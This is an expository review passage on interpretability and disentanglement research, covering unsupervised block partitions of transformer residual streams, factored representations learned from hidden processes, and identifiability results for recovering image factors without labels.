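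In some cases, one block had a much larger effect than any other. Replacing one block of 64 dimensions at layer 4 changed the gap between the two names' scores by 3.60, while no other block changed it by more than 0.03. For the year, replacing one block lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, and the next most important block lowered it by 5.4.

The clustered features come closest. Huang and Hahn grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity, then turned the clusters into orthogonal blocks one at a time. Before any division by size or variance, these blocks concentrated two of the variables better than neighbor distance minimization did, scoring 0.73 against 0.63 for name position at layer 8 and 0.74 against 0.50 for the repeated name.

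The Gini coefficient measures whether a variable is concentrated in one block, but not what else that block holds, which RAVEL's isolation score is meant to measure. The method is less likely than distributed alignment search to find a dormant pathway, because it never trains on the model's output. A partition that mixed a varying axis with a dormant one would also leave two highly dependent blocks, which the method is designed to avoid.

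### How much supervision the settings bring in

Huang and Hahn chose the method's settings by its scores on these same five tests, so the result involves some supervision. They tried 24 combinations of merging threshold, training length and number of candidate neighbors, and reported the best. The average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. Even the worst combination beat both versions of principal components, and 22 of the 24 beat the clustered features, whose settings Huang and Hahn also chose using these tests.

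This selection can't explain the main result, because choosing one of 24 options gives less than five bits of information, far too little to specify a rotation of 768 dimensions. But the method is more sensitive to the text on which the activations were recorded. Huang and Hahn used MiniPile, a varied collection. When they switched to OpenWebText, which is closer to GPT-2's training data, the best of six settings scored only 0.61. They suspect that MiniPile's diversity helps. In a model with no known circuits, it would be hard to tell which text gave the better partition.

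### Naming the blocks

People have to name the blocks themselves because the partition is learned without labels. Huang and Hahn recorded about 1.2 million activations from GPT-2. To interpret a block, they took one activation and searched for others that pointed in nearly the same direction within that block. They then read the matches to see what the texts had in common.

Four blocks gave different kinds of match for one occurrence of the word "a", at about the 118th token of a text on software licences. One matched it to other occurrences of "a", another to tokens that also followed "under", a third to tokens at about the same position in their texts, and the fourth to passages about licences or permission. Each block usually encoded the same kind of information for other tokens. One exception is a block that registers whether the current token has appeared before and, if it hasn't, seems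 to encode the token itself.

The partition is also coarse. Five of the 11 blocks at layer 4 encode the last few tokens in slightly different ways, and together they take up 512 of the 768 dimensions. Huang and Hahn started with blocks of 32 dimensions and could only merge them, so their method could not isolate a variable with few possible values, such as sentiment, in a block smaller than 32 dimensions.

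Huang and Hahn found no clear meaning for two of the 11 blocks at layer 4 and four of the 13 at layer 9. In one of these, nearly all activations point in the same direction and differ only in length. A similar block at layer 8 had the largest effect on name position, changing the gap between the two names' scores by 2.31, compared with 0.78 for the block with the next-largest effect. They suggest that it may be part of a general signal to ignore certain parts of the text. The block measurably affects the network's computation even though people reading its examples could not say what it represents.

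### Remembered facts and facts in the prompt

Huang and Hahn also applied the method to two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. No detailed circuits were available for these models, so they wrote prompts in which two sources of information conflict. For example, one prompt includes the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model later has to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can repeat "Literature" from the prompt or answer "Physics" from memory.

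They used two kinds of altered prompt as sources for the swap. In one, an invented name replaces both mentions of Planck, so the model cannot rely on memory. In the other, the invented name replaces only the first mention, so the prompt no longer contains any information about Planck's prize. Each swap covered one block at every token.

In Qwen, the unmodified model gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. Replacing one 256-dimensional block with its values from the prompts with two invented names raised this to 100%, as if the remembered information about the person had been removed. Using values from the other altered prompts instead left the share of remembered answers unchanged. Another block, of 64 dimensions, mattered only for information from the prompt. Gemma also had blocks that mainly affected one source. When the blocks were defined by the original axes, random rotations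 or principal components, those that mattered for one source tended to matter for the other too.

This is good evidence that the method finds separable functions, though Huang and Hahn are cautious about saying what the blocks contain. A block could affect remembered answers because it holds the fact, or because it holds the name the model uses to look up the fact. As with GPT-2, they tried several settings for each model and kept the best.

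The prompts used names from the RAVEL benchmark, but Huang and Hahn did not try to separate RAVEL's attributes. They expected their method to merge many of them. For example, a city's country determines its continent, so their mutual information is as high as the continent's entropy allows, and no criterion based on independence would give them separate blocks. Distributed alignment search can at least try to separate country from continent, because a researcher specifies which answers should change and which should not. Without such information, Huang and Hahn's method cannot separate concepts that don't vary independently in the text, even though people often distinguish them.

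### A split based on the model's prediction

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) divides the residual stream into four parts using a fixed recipe instead of a trained rotation. P is the projection of the activation onto the output vector of the token the model predicts. D contains the leading principal components of what is left, calculated across a set of prompts. S contains the next few components, and F is everything else. P, D and S together have fewer than 30 dimensions, so F makes up more than 99% of the space.

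The letters stand for "predictive", "discriminative", "situational" and "framework". Guda describes the four parts as strictly orthogonal, but the definitions guarantee this only for D, S and F. P need not be orthogonal to them, because its direction differs from prompt to prompt while the directions for D and S are shared. Suppose two prompts have the same activation, (1, 1), at a middle layer but lead to predictions along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Removing P leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which differ along (1, −1). For the first prompt, P is (1, 0) and D is (−0.5, 0.5), at an angle of 135 degrees. In real models the overlap should be much smaller.

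Guda also reports that the prediction direction is nearly orthogonal to the main directions of variation, with average angles of 84 to 87 degrees across three sets of prompts. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically make an angle of about 87 degrees with a 12-dimensional subspace, so these angles aren't evidence that the network actively keeps its prediction separate from them.

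The interventions are more informative. In ten models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within one part, about 70% of the way through the network, at every step of text generation. The rotation preserves the length of the component in that part but scrambles its direction. The prompts were 80 story openings such as "The submarine had been underwater for three weeks." The table compares the results with the unmodified output. Its last row is for the leading principal components inside F.

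| Rotated part | Average number of tokens before the first change | Changed at the first token | Different kind of response | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.2 | 64.0% | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| S | 5.6 | 28.2% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Leading components of F | 6.5 | 23.1% | 6.5% | 9.0% |

Rotating D could make a model comment on the prompt instead of continuing the story, while after rotating S, the model usually began as before and then told a different story. Rotating a random 12-dimensional subspace left the response essentially the same in 67.2% of cases and changed its kind in only 1.5%.

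But the next components, taken from inside F, behave like S even though they are orthogonal to it. The boundary between S and F therefore doesn't separate two functions. Guda accepts this and describes the parts as cuts through a continuous range, not as modules. The difference between D and S may also be partly due to the size of the disturbance, because D contains the directions in which the prompts differ most, so scrambling it probably changes the activation more. The random control has as many dimensions as D but less variance.

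The names fit poorly in other ways too. Guda expected D to track the surface form of a prompt and S to encode which question the prompt contained. On short factual and logical questions, rewording a question barely moved D in the instruction-tuned models, and near the end of the network D usually separated the questions better than S did. The rotations also couldn't test P, because P is a single direction and there is nothing to rotate within it.

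The network depends on F, even though F is a remainder defined only by subtraction. When Guda scrambled all of F once, early in the network, only 6.1% of outputs on a varied set of prompts stayed the same. When Guda instead halved F's length, 38.8% did. Rotating only the directions in which F changes most from one token to the next made 92.3% of responses incoherent.

The evidence is weakest on whether the prediction itself matters. As a control, Guda ordered the directions by variance alone and measured how much more tightly the prompts clustered in the early parts than in the later ones. The control reproduced 80% of this difference on similar prompts but only 46% on varied ones. It also formed its parts differently, so the shortfall may not come from leaving out the prediction. Guda did not try replacing P with another token's output vector or a random vector. Since P is a single direction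 that overlaps little with the main components, D and S are probably close to what ordinary principal component analysis would give.

### Updates along and across the residual stream

Another label-free split concerns what each layer adds. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, take the incoming state z as the reference direction and divide the layer's update Δ into a parallel part αz and a perpendicular part Δ⊥, with α = (Δ·z)/(z·z). The new state is then

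z + Δ = (1 + α)z + Δ⊥.

The parallel part only rescales the existing state, as in the hallucination method that treated orthogonal head outputs as possible noise. This work directly tests the effect of weakening each part.

He and colleagues multiplied one part at a time by various factors in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing the perpendicular part raised perplexity by tens of thousands of points for the attention updates and by millions for the MLP updates. Changing the parallel part did much less damage, although large changes to it in the MLP updates were still seriously harmful.

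This asymmetry is unsurprising, since the perpendicular part has all but one of the dimensions and normalization undoes much of any rescaling. He and colleagues call the perpendicular part "semantic steering" and the parallel part "magnitude modulation". The latter name is accurate, but the perpendicular part includes everything new that a layer contributes, from grammar to facts, so this split doesn't isolate a concept.

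The result also depends on where one makes the split. Inside an attention head, each token receives a weighted sum of "value" vectors from itself and earlier tokens. In experiments by He and colleagues, this sum was split into parts parallel and perpendicular to the token's own value vector. Removing the whole parallel part lowered average accuracy on seven standard tests from 61.6% to 53.4%, because it also removed the token's own contribution to the sum. When they kept that contribution and removed only the parallel part of what came from other tokens, accuracy was 60.1%. In a model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy was 73.4% with nothing removed, 63.4% after the first kind of removal and 73.3% after the second.

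Yet models trained from the start without the parallel part in value space did slightly better than normal ones. Average accuracy on six tests rose from 58.5% to 59.2% with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 60.2% to 61.7% with 2.7 billion. A trained model can therefore depend heavily on a component that a model of the same size doesn't need if it is trained without it.

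## Small transformers trained on five hidden processes

Neighbor distance minimization can find orthogonal blocks in a trained network, but it doesn't explain why training would produce them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) propose that if the process that generates the data has parts, and each token gives separate evidence about each part, then learning to predict the next token is enough to make a network represent the parts in orthogonal subspaces. They tested this on small transformers trained on artificial data whose parts they knew exactly.

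### Five processes, one token

The data come from five random processes that run side by side. Three are Mess3 processes, each with three hidden states and three possible outputs. At each step, a Mess3 process keeps its state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then outputs the number of its new state with probability 0.6, or each of the other two numbers with probability 0.2. The other two are Bloch Walk processes, each with four possible outputs. A point in a disc holds all the information needed to predict a Bloch Walk process, but no finite set of hidden states reproduces it exactly.

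At every step, the five outputs are combined into one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. In one possible numbering, token 308 represents the outputs 2, 0, 1, 3 and 2, and token 309 represents 0, 1, 1, 3 and 2. The transformer receives only the tokens, so its input doesn't show that these two share three of their five outputs, or even that each token combines five outputs.

### Two ways to keep track

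A predictive vector holds all the information from the sequence so far that helps predict the rest. For one Mess3 process, it consists of the probabilities of the three hidden states. Before any output, it is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). After an output of 0 it becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and after a second 0 it is about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13). The three probabilities sum to 1, so they vary in two dimensions. The predictive vector of a Bloch Walk process also varies in two dimensions.

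A network could track all five processes jointly, with a probability for every combination of states. That takes 3⁵ = 243 numbers, which vary in 242 dimensions because they sum to 1. (The Bloch Walk processes have no list of states, but each still contributes a factor of three.) The network could instead use a factored representation, with a separate predictive vector for each process. Each vector varies in two dimensions, so all five together vary in only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

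A smaller example with two processes of two states each shows what the extra dimensions contain. Let p and q be the probabilities that the processes are in their first states. If the processes are independent, the joint probabilities are pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). When multiplied out, these contain three varying quantities: p, q and pq. The factored representation keeps only p and q. It can omit the extra dimension, pq, without losing information because p and q determine it.

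This works for as long as the hidden states remain independent given the tokens so far. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix of probabilities for moving between joint hidden states while producing token x. The processes are conditionally independent if this matrix factors for every token:

T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅⁽ˣ⁾,

where ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. Each token then updates each process's probabilities separately, and joint probabilities that start as a product remain one. The merged tokens satisfy this condition, since each token fixes all five outputs.

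An unreliable observation can make independent variables correlated. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a witness reports the result correctly half the time and names one of the four combinations at random the other half. After a report of two heads, the probability of two heads is 0.625 and that of each other combination is 0.125. Each coin has a 0.75 probability of heads, so if the coins were independent, the probability would be 0.5625 for two heads and 0.0625 for two tails. The coins are correlated because either the whole report is reliable or none of it is. A factored representation stores only the two 0.75 probabilities, so it loses this correlation, which amounts to 0.07 bits.

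### Eleven dimensions

The main model had four layers and 120-dimensional activations, and it trained on sequences of eight tokens. Linear regression on the model's activations recovered the predictive vector of every process. This result alone can't distinguish the joint representation from the factored one, because the factored one is a linear function of the joint one. With two processes, for example, adding pq and p(1 − q) gives p.

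The number of dimensions distinguishes the joint representation from the factored one. The joint representation has 242 dimensions, which vary by very different amounts, so about 135 would explain 95% of the variance, compared with 10 for the factored representation. In the untrained transformer, about 100 dimensions were needed to explain 95% of the variance. During training this number fell below 10 and then settled at 11.

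With 120 entries, the main model had no room for 135 dimensions in any case. The results from models with 480 entries are therefore more important, because these models had room for the full joint representation and were still close to the factored prediction. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens made no meaningful difference.

However, the joint representation may be an unlikely alternative because of how a transformer produces its output. The output layer computes a score for each token and exponentiates it, so adding scores multiplies probabilities. For independent processes, the correct score is a sum of five terms, one for each process's output. These sums vary in only 12 dimensions, two for each process with three outputs and three for each with four. Shai and colleagues measured the activations after the last layer, just before the output layer. In their data, a process's predictive vector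 and its next-output probabilities also determine each other. Activations that held only the information needed to compute the scores would therefore look factored too.

The factoring appears at the start of the network as well as the end. The trained table of token vectors, where the transformer looks up each token before its first layer, also has about 12 dimensions of appreciable size, and different dimensions group the tokens by the outputs of different processes. The table has no such structure before training.

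### Finding the subspace of each process

To find where the model represents one process, Shai and colleagues ran it on many sequences in which only that process's outputs varied and the other four processes' outputs stayed fixed. They subtracted the average activation, which removes the contribution of the four fixed processes if the processes' contributions add together. They repeated this for many choices of the fixed outputs, pooled the results, and took the principal components as the process's subspace.

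The three Mess3 processes each needed two dimensions to explain 95% of the variance, as predicted, while the two Bloch Walk processes each needed four instead of the predicted two. These add up to 14, compared with 12 for the pooled data from all five processes. Before training, the sum was far larger than the number for the pooled data.

A match between these two numbers shows only that the subspaces have no direction in common, although the paper treats it as a sign of orthogonality. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) each span one dimension and together span two, but the angle between them is 53 degrees. A second measure, the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, tests for right angles. It fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of processes, although only for the first two components of each. The comparison with the untrained model shows that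 these right angles were not simply a result of the space having many dimensions.

The theory predicts the number of dimensions more firmly than the angles. Any ten linearly independent directions could hold the same information, and oblique projections could read it. Something else must explain the right angles, such as the effect of gradient descent that Jiang and colleagues proposed for word vectors.

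The transformer learned without any information about the parts, but the experimenters needed a great deal of information to find them. They had to hold four processes fixed and vary the fifth, which requires knowing how the tokens are built. Doing this with real text would require passages that differ in exactly one hidden respect, which is the same kind of supervision as matched translations.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained another small transformer on five processes of the same two kinds and tried to find them from the activations alone. Clusters of sparse autoencoder features matched all five, with an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.61, though Levinson used the known answers to help choose the settings. Levinson also reports that the processes share directions, because every plot of a few principal components that clearly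 showed one process also showed another. This is weak evidence against orthogonality, since principal components can mix orthogonal subspaces that have similar variance.

### Dependence, noise and recurrent networks

Conditional independence allows the processes to influence one another through their visible outputs. In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the processes in a chain, where each process's output selected the parameters of the next. This correlated the hidden states across sequences, but each token still updated them separately. The transformer again needed only 10 dimensions for 95% of the variance. So the condition for a factored representation is weaker than the independence between blocks that Huang and Hahn look for. The vary-one procedure doesn't work for the chain because changing one process's outputs also changes how later ones behave.

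A third experiment broke conditional independence by randomly replacing some of the real tokens with random ones. At every noise level up to 50%, the activations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps and later spread into more. With 5% noise or less, they stayed close to the factored form throughout training, but with more noise they gradually moved away from it.

Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias towards factoring, because the model adopts the factored form even when it makes predictions worse. But gradient descent tends to first learn whatever reduces the error most, and early in training that may be the separate probabilities. In the coin example, the report carries 0.45 bits about the two coins, and the separate probabilities capture 0.38 bits of that. The share is smaller with more coins. The experiment shows the order in which the model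 learns, but not whether that order comes from a bias towards factoring or from a bias towards large, easy gains.

Older recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, gave similar but less sharp results. A network with 32 entries needed about 10 dimensions, and one with 64 needed about 16. A network with 256 entries had room for the joint representation but still ended much closer to the factored representation. LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design, spread their activations over more dimensions even at the smallest size.

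### The case for fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce the opposite of a factored representation. They hypothesise that networks learn representations that are fractured, with one concept split into several redundant pieces, and entangled, with behaviours that should be independent affecting one another. A network would have both faults if it counted bricks and apples by separate mechanisms and its counting depended on the kind of object.

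Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among 15 variants. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull.

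The pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing certain single weights opens the mouth or closes an eye. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetrical only at the output, and changing any weight distorts the skull in ways that aren't meaningful. Kumar and colleagues also looked along principal components and changed the weights in random directions, because a rotation might reveal cleaner features in the trained network, as it does in distributed alignment search. The contrast between the networks remained.

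This doesn't contradict the five-process result, because the training data differ. In Shai and colleagues' data, each process varies independently over a huge number of sequences, and a model that separates them predicts better with fewer dimensions. The skull never changes during training, so the data contain no evidence that the width of its mouth could vary separately from everything else. In Picbreeder, that information could come from the people who chose which variants to keep, and they had selected a symmetrical pattern long before the skull appeared. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many different skulls might unify the representation, but they did not test this.

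Most of Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but got 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, which they say could mean either that its arithmetic is unified or that more training examples have hidden the fact that it isn't. If correct answers fit both explanations, behaviour alone can support their hypothesis but can hardly refute it.

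The Othello model provides more direct evidence that a model can represent its conclusions neatly even when it computes them in a fragmented way. Linear probes read its board almost perfectly, but other researchers found that it computes the board with many narrow rules. One rule applies only when the last move was on a particular square and two neighbouring squares are occupied. The experiments with five processes examined only the models' representations, not how the models compute them.

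### Tests in pretrained language models

The experiment is hard to repeat on a large model because nobody knows the hidden factors of ordinary text. Levinson searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form triangles or tetrahedra, the shapes that probabilities over three or four states would produce. Five of the 13 candidate groups predicted the next token better than any of their individual features did. Only one of these five also gave a positive result when Levinson used it to steer the model. That group seems to concern grammatical person, and it scored 0.42, not far above the 0.36 of the best randomly assembled group.

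*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a compromise, text that looks natural but contains a planted variable with eight states. The residual stream of a model trained on this text held a noisy version of the ideal probabilities for the states. Because the text contains only one planted variable, the experiment can't show whether a model represents several variables separately.

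In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) tested two variables in ten existing models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They built documents from short sentences such as "The lamp is bright" and "Der Fluss ist breit", switching the language every three sentences and the topic every four. The two variables were "timers", the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic switch. They analysed three values of each timer.

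For each timer, the average activations for the three values span a plane. The researchers removed one plane at a time and trained new linear probes on different documents. The table shows the probes' average accuracy in percent (chance is 33.3%).

| Timer | Nothing removed | Its own plane removed | The other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7 | 42.6 | 88.8 |
| Topic | 48.6 | 39.9 | 48.1 |

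Erasing either timer does little harm to the other, but their planes are far from orthogonal. The smallest angle between them averages 53.9 degrees, compared with 79.7 degrees for unrelated planes in the same space. A probe confined to the topic plane also predicts the language timer at 16.6 points above chance. Planes computed from shuffled labels gave about 11 points, so some of that effect is not specific to the topic plane.

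The overlap probably reflects something the timers share. In another test with six kinds of event, a single plane for "time since the last event" captured 78.5% of the signal in the separate planes. In the main experiment, removing the direction that the language and topic planes most nearly share raised the angle between what was left from about 55 to 78 degrees.

The theory's central prediction, that the timers' contributions add, held up better than its prediction that they are orthogonal. If a model represents the timers separately, the average activation for each of the nine combinations of timer values should be a sum of one part for each timer. These sums vary in 2 + 2 = 4 dimensions, while a joint representation could use 3 × 3 − 1 = 8. Departures from the sum made up 10.1% of the variation among the nine averages, and sampling error alone would produce about 5.2%. With shuffled labels,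 the figure was about 50%. The additive description also predicted the averages in new documents slightly better than nine separately measured averages did, explaining 81.0% of the variance compared with 78.2%. The separation became less clean with longer timers, but it persisted with 51 values and in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

It is less clear that the models use these planes. Moving an activation from one timer value to another changed the probe's reading as intended in 94.2% of cases. The position in the switching schedule also affected whether the models expected English or German next. But moving the language timer from 1 to 2 changed this expectation no more, on average, than an equally large change to the topic timer. Zhang and Marin-Llobet edited one token at one middle layer, so the models may carry the same information in places the edit did not reach.

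## Recovering the factors behind images without labels

Shai and colleagues could find each process's subspace only because they knew how they had built the data. Nobody has that knowledge about photographs in advance, and researchers disagree about whether a method can recover factors such as shape, colour and position from unlabelled images alone.

In the usual setup, a generator f turns a list of factors z into an image x = f(z), and the method receives only the images. The factors are identifiable if the images, together with the assumptions about f and z, determine them up to their order and a separate rescaling of each one. For example, a method may return the logarithm of an object's size, or list size second instead of first, but it may not mix size and brightness in one output.

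### The rotation problem

Suppose the images vary in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂. The two are independent, and each has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new factor again has variance ½(1 + 1) = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are also independent, so u has the same distribution as z, and its axes are still at right angles. A second generator could turn u back into z and then apply f, and it would produce the same images equally often. Increasing u₁ makes an object larger and brighter, while increasing u₂ makes it smaller and brighter. More images would not help to choose between the two descriptions, because both give the same distribution of images.

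If the factors were instead spread evenly over a square, the rotation would turn the square into a diamond. At the left and right corners of the diamond, u₂ can only be zero, so u₁ and u₂ are no longer independent. Independent component analysis, an older statistical method, uses such dependence to recover independent factors from linear mixtures, but that is not enough when the generator is nonlinear.

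In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this by hiding a rotation inside a nonlinear map:

1. Replace each factor by its quantile, the proportion of values below it. The quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each quantile by the value that has the same quantile in a standard Gaussian distribution.
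3. Rotate the result.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

If the factors are already uniform, the second step maps the point (0.84, 0.5) to (1, 0), the 45-degree rotation maps that to (0.71, −0.71), and undoing the second step gives (0.76, 0.24). The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. Raising only the first original factor from 0.5 to 0.84 therefore changes both new factors, yet the new factors are also uniform and independent.

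The theorem applies to any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. Infinitely many other sets of factors have the same distribution and are such that changing one original factor changes every new one. Any representation that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the others, and a method that uses only images cannot identify the right set.

However, the theorem places no restrictions on the generator, and real generators may have structure that a method could exploit. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged this from the start. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may "naturally converge" to the true factors.

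### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of variational autoencoder to see what happens in practice. A variational autoencoder has an encoder network, which turns an image into a Gaussian distribution over a short list of latent variables (ten in this study), and a decoder network, which reconstructs the image from a random draw from that distribution. The training loss penalises poor reconstructions and encoder distributions that differ from independent standard Gaussians. The six methods strengthen or change the second penalty in different ways. Two penalise total correlation, the measure of dependence that Huang and Hahn use for blocks of the residual stream.

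The researchers trained each of six methods on seven datasets with six penalty settings and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. The datasets contained simple images, such as cars seen from different angles, whose factors were known, so the researchers could score how well each model had separated the factors.

The method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and the method and penalty setting together explained 59%. The other 41% came from the random seed, and differences between seeds were often large enough for a run with a poor setting to outscore one with a good setting.

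Someone without labels would therefore need another way to recognise a good run. Locatello and colleagues tried scores that require no labels, such as reconstruction error, but found no consistent relationship with disentanglement. They also used labels to choose settings on one dataset, then compared a model trained with those settings to a randomly selected one. When only the seed changed, the chosen settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the disentanglement measure also changed.

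The methods did not reliably achieve even the independence they aim for. Stronger penalties generally made random draws from the encoder's distribution less correlated. But researchers normally use the mean of that distribution as the representation, and the means usually became more correlated.

Some models in these experiments separated the factors well, but finding those models required labels. The experiments cover only one family of models on simple images, so they don't show that every label-free method will fail.

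### Why autoencoders often find principal components

Rotating independent standard Gaussians leaves their distribution unchanged, so it is surprising that these models ever separate factors. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, attribute this separation to the encoder's noise. The encoder usually adds noise to each latent variable separately, and this favours decoders in which different variables change the image in orthogonal directions.

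Suppose one latent variable changes the image by (3, 0) and another by (0, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, the new variables change it by (3, 1)/√2 and (−3, 1)/√2, whose dot product is −4. Raising both new variables together changes the image much less than raising one and lowering the other. The best noise would therefore be large when it moves both variables in the same direction and small when it moves them in opposite directions, but an encoder that adds noise to each variable independently cannot do this. Such an encoder works better with the original variables, whose axes are the principal components.

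If both variables change the image by the same amount, the rotated effects are still orthogonal and the ambiguity returns. Even when the principal components are unique, they need not match the factors a person would name.

### Factors with orthogonal effects

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, turn this tendency into an assumption about the generator. Their first condition is that a small change in one factor changes the image in a direction orthogonal to the effect of every other factor:

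(∂f/∂zᵢ)·(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j, at every point z.

The derivatives ∂f/∂zᵢ are the columns of the generator's Jacobian matrix, so this property is called Jacobian orthogonality.

In an image of a bright bar on a dark background, moving the bar's centre to the right darkens the pixels at the left edge and brightens those at the right edge, an effect of (−1, 1). Widening the bar with its centre fixed brightens both edges equally, by (½, ½). The dot product of these effects is zero, so centre and width satisfy the condition. The left edge and width do not, because moving the left edge with the width fixed has the effect (−1, 1), widening the bar with the left edge fixed has the effect (0, 1), and the dot product is 1.

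But the positions of the left and right edges also satisfy the condition, since they affect different pixels. Jacobian orthogonality alone therefore doesn't determine whether the factors are the edge positions or the centre and width. Simon and colleagues make the same point with the position of a ball on a field, which can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and angle.

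They resolve this by requiring that all combinations of factor values can occur. If the images include every width at every centre position, centre and width meet this requirement, but the edges don't, because the possible positions of the left edge depend on the right edge. The edges are the factors if the images instead include every combination of edge positions. Which factors count as the true ones therefore depends on which combinations the dataset includes.

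The factors may still be correlated, as long as every combination is possible. Temperature and altitude meet this condition, for example, because someone can heat a room on a mountain, but a city's country and continent do not.

A further regularity condition limits how the effects may change from point to point. Take two permitted generators that produce the same images, and let R(u) be the rotation between their sets of effect directions at the point u. If R stays constant to every order when the factors vary one at a time from u, it must also stay constant when they vary together. This excludes, for example, a rotation by the angle u₁u₂, which stays at zero when either factor changes alone from the origin but not when both change.

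Simon and colleagues justify the regularity condition by arguing that any purely joint effect would belong to no individual factor. They treat this condition and Jacobian orthogonality as part of the definition of a concept rather than as properties to check in a dataset. This makes the theorem cleaner but leaves open how many of the factors people care about satisfy the definition.

### How the proof works

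Suppose two generators, f and g, satisfy the conditions and produce the same distribution of images. Let h be the map that converts g's factors into f's. The effects of both sets of factors lie within the same surface of possible images, and each set is orthogonal. The Jacobian of h must therefore have the form

J_h = D_f⁻¹ R D_g,

where D_f and D_g are diagonal matrices holding the sizes of the effects, and R is the rotation described above (it may also include a reflection). The proof has to show that R only reorders the axes or reverses their signs. Each of f's factors then depends on just one of g's, which is what identifiability requires.

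When the factors are independent, converting each one to its quantile turns both sets of possible factor values into a cube. If the generators stay smooth and well behaved up to the boundary, the map between the cubes sends faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners. Movement within a face therefore maps to movement within a face, which fixes one column of R there. On an edge, enough faces meet to fix every column, so R can only reorder or flip the axes. Because R is continuous, it is constant along the edge.

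A corner of the cube has one edge for each factor. R is constant along all of these edges, so it doesn't change when any single factor varies. The regularity condition extends this to joint changes. The generators are also real-analytic, so their behaviour near one point determines their behaviour everywhere, and R is therefore constant throughout the cube.

If the factors have unlimited range, as Gaussian ones do, one fixed rotation can remain undetermined. That rotation has to turn independent factors into other independent factors. A rotation that mixes two factors can do this only if both are Gaussian, as in the size and brightness example. The theorem therefore allows at most one Gaussian factor, as does linear independent component analysis.

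This last step cannot be used when the factors depend on one another. Simon and colleagues instead require that each factor has a bounded range and that all combinations of values are possible. The possible values then fill a box. Rescaling each factor separately turns the box into a cube, and the argument from faces, edges and corners works without independence.

### Tests with normalizing flows

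Simon and colleagues tested the theory on normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that learn to convert a simple distribution into the distribution of the data. They generated data from three, six or nine factors, either independent or dependent, and trained 720 models with and without a penalty for non-orthogonal effects. The penalty is

C = Σᵢ log ‖∂g/∂zᵢ‖ − log |det J_g|,

where g is the learned generator and J_g is its Jacobian. It compares the product of the effects' lengths with the volume of the box they span, and it is zero only when the effects are orthogonal. For the effects (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both lengths are 1 and the determinant is 0.8, so the penalty is −log 0.8, or 0.22.

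The table shows average results for six independent factors. The first row gives the rank correlation between each true factor and the learned variable matched to it. The second shows how much more information the best variable has about a factor than the second-best, as a share of the factor's entropy. The last column is for β-TCVAE, one of the autoencoders that penalise total correlation.

| Measure | Flow, no penalty | Flow, penalty | Variational autoencoder | β-TCVAE |
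|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true factors | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Information gap | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.71 is a poor result, because rotating two Gaussian factors by 45 degrees mixes them equally but still leaves a correlation of about 0.7 with each. All the flows fitted the data about equally well, so a good fit is little evidence that a model has found the true factors. Performance was similar for dependent factors but declined with nine factors. Simon and colleagues think that training with nine factors more often gets stuck in solutions where the factors' effects are orthogonal locally but the overall shape is distorted.

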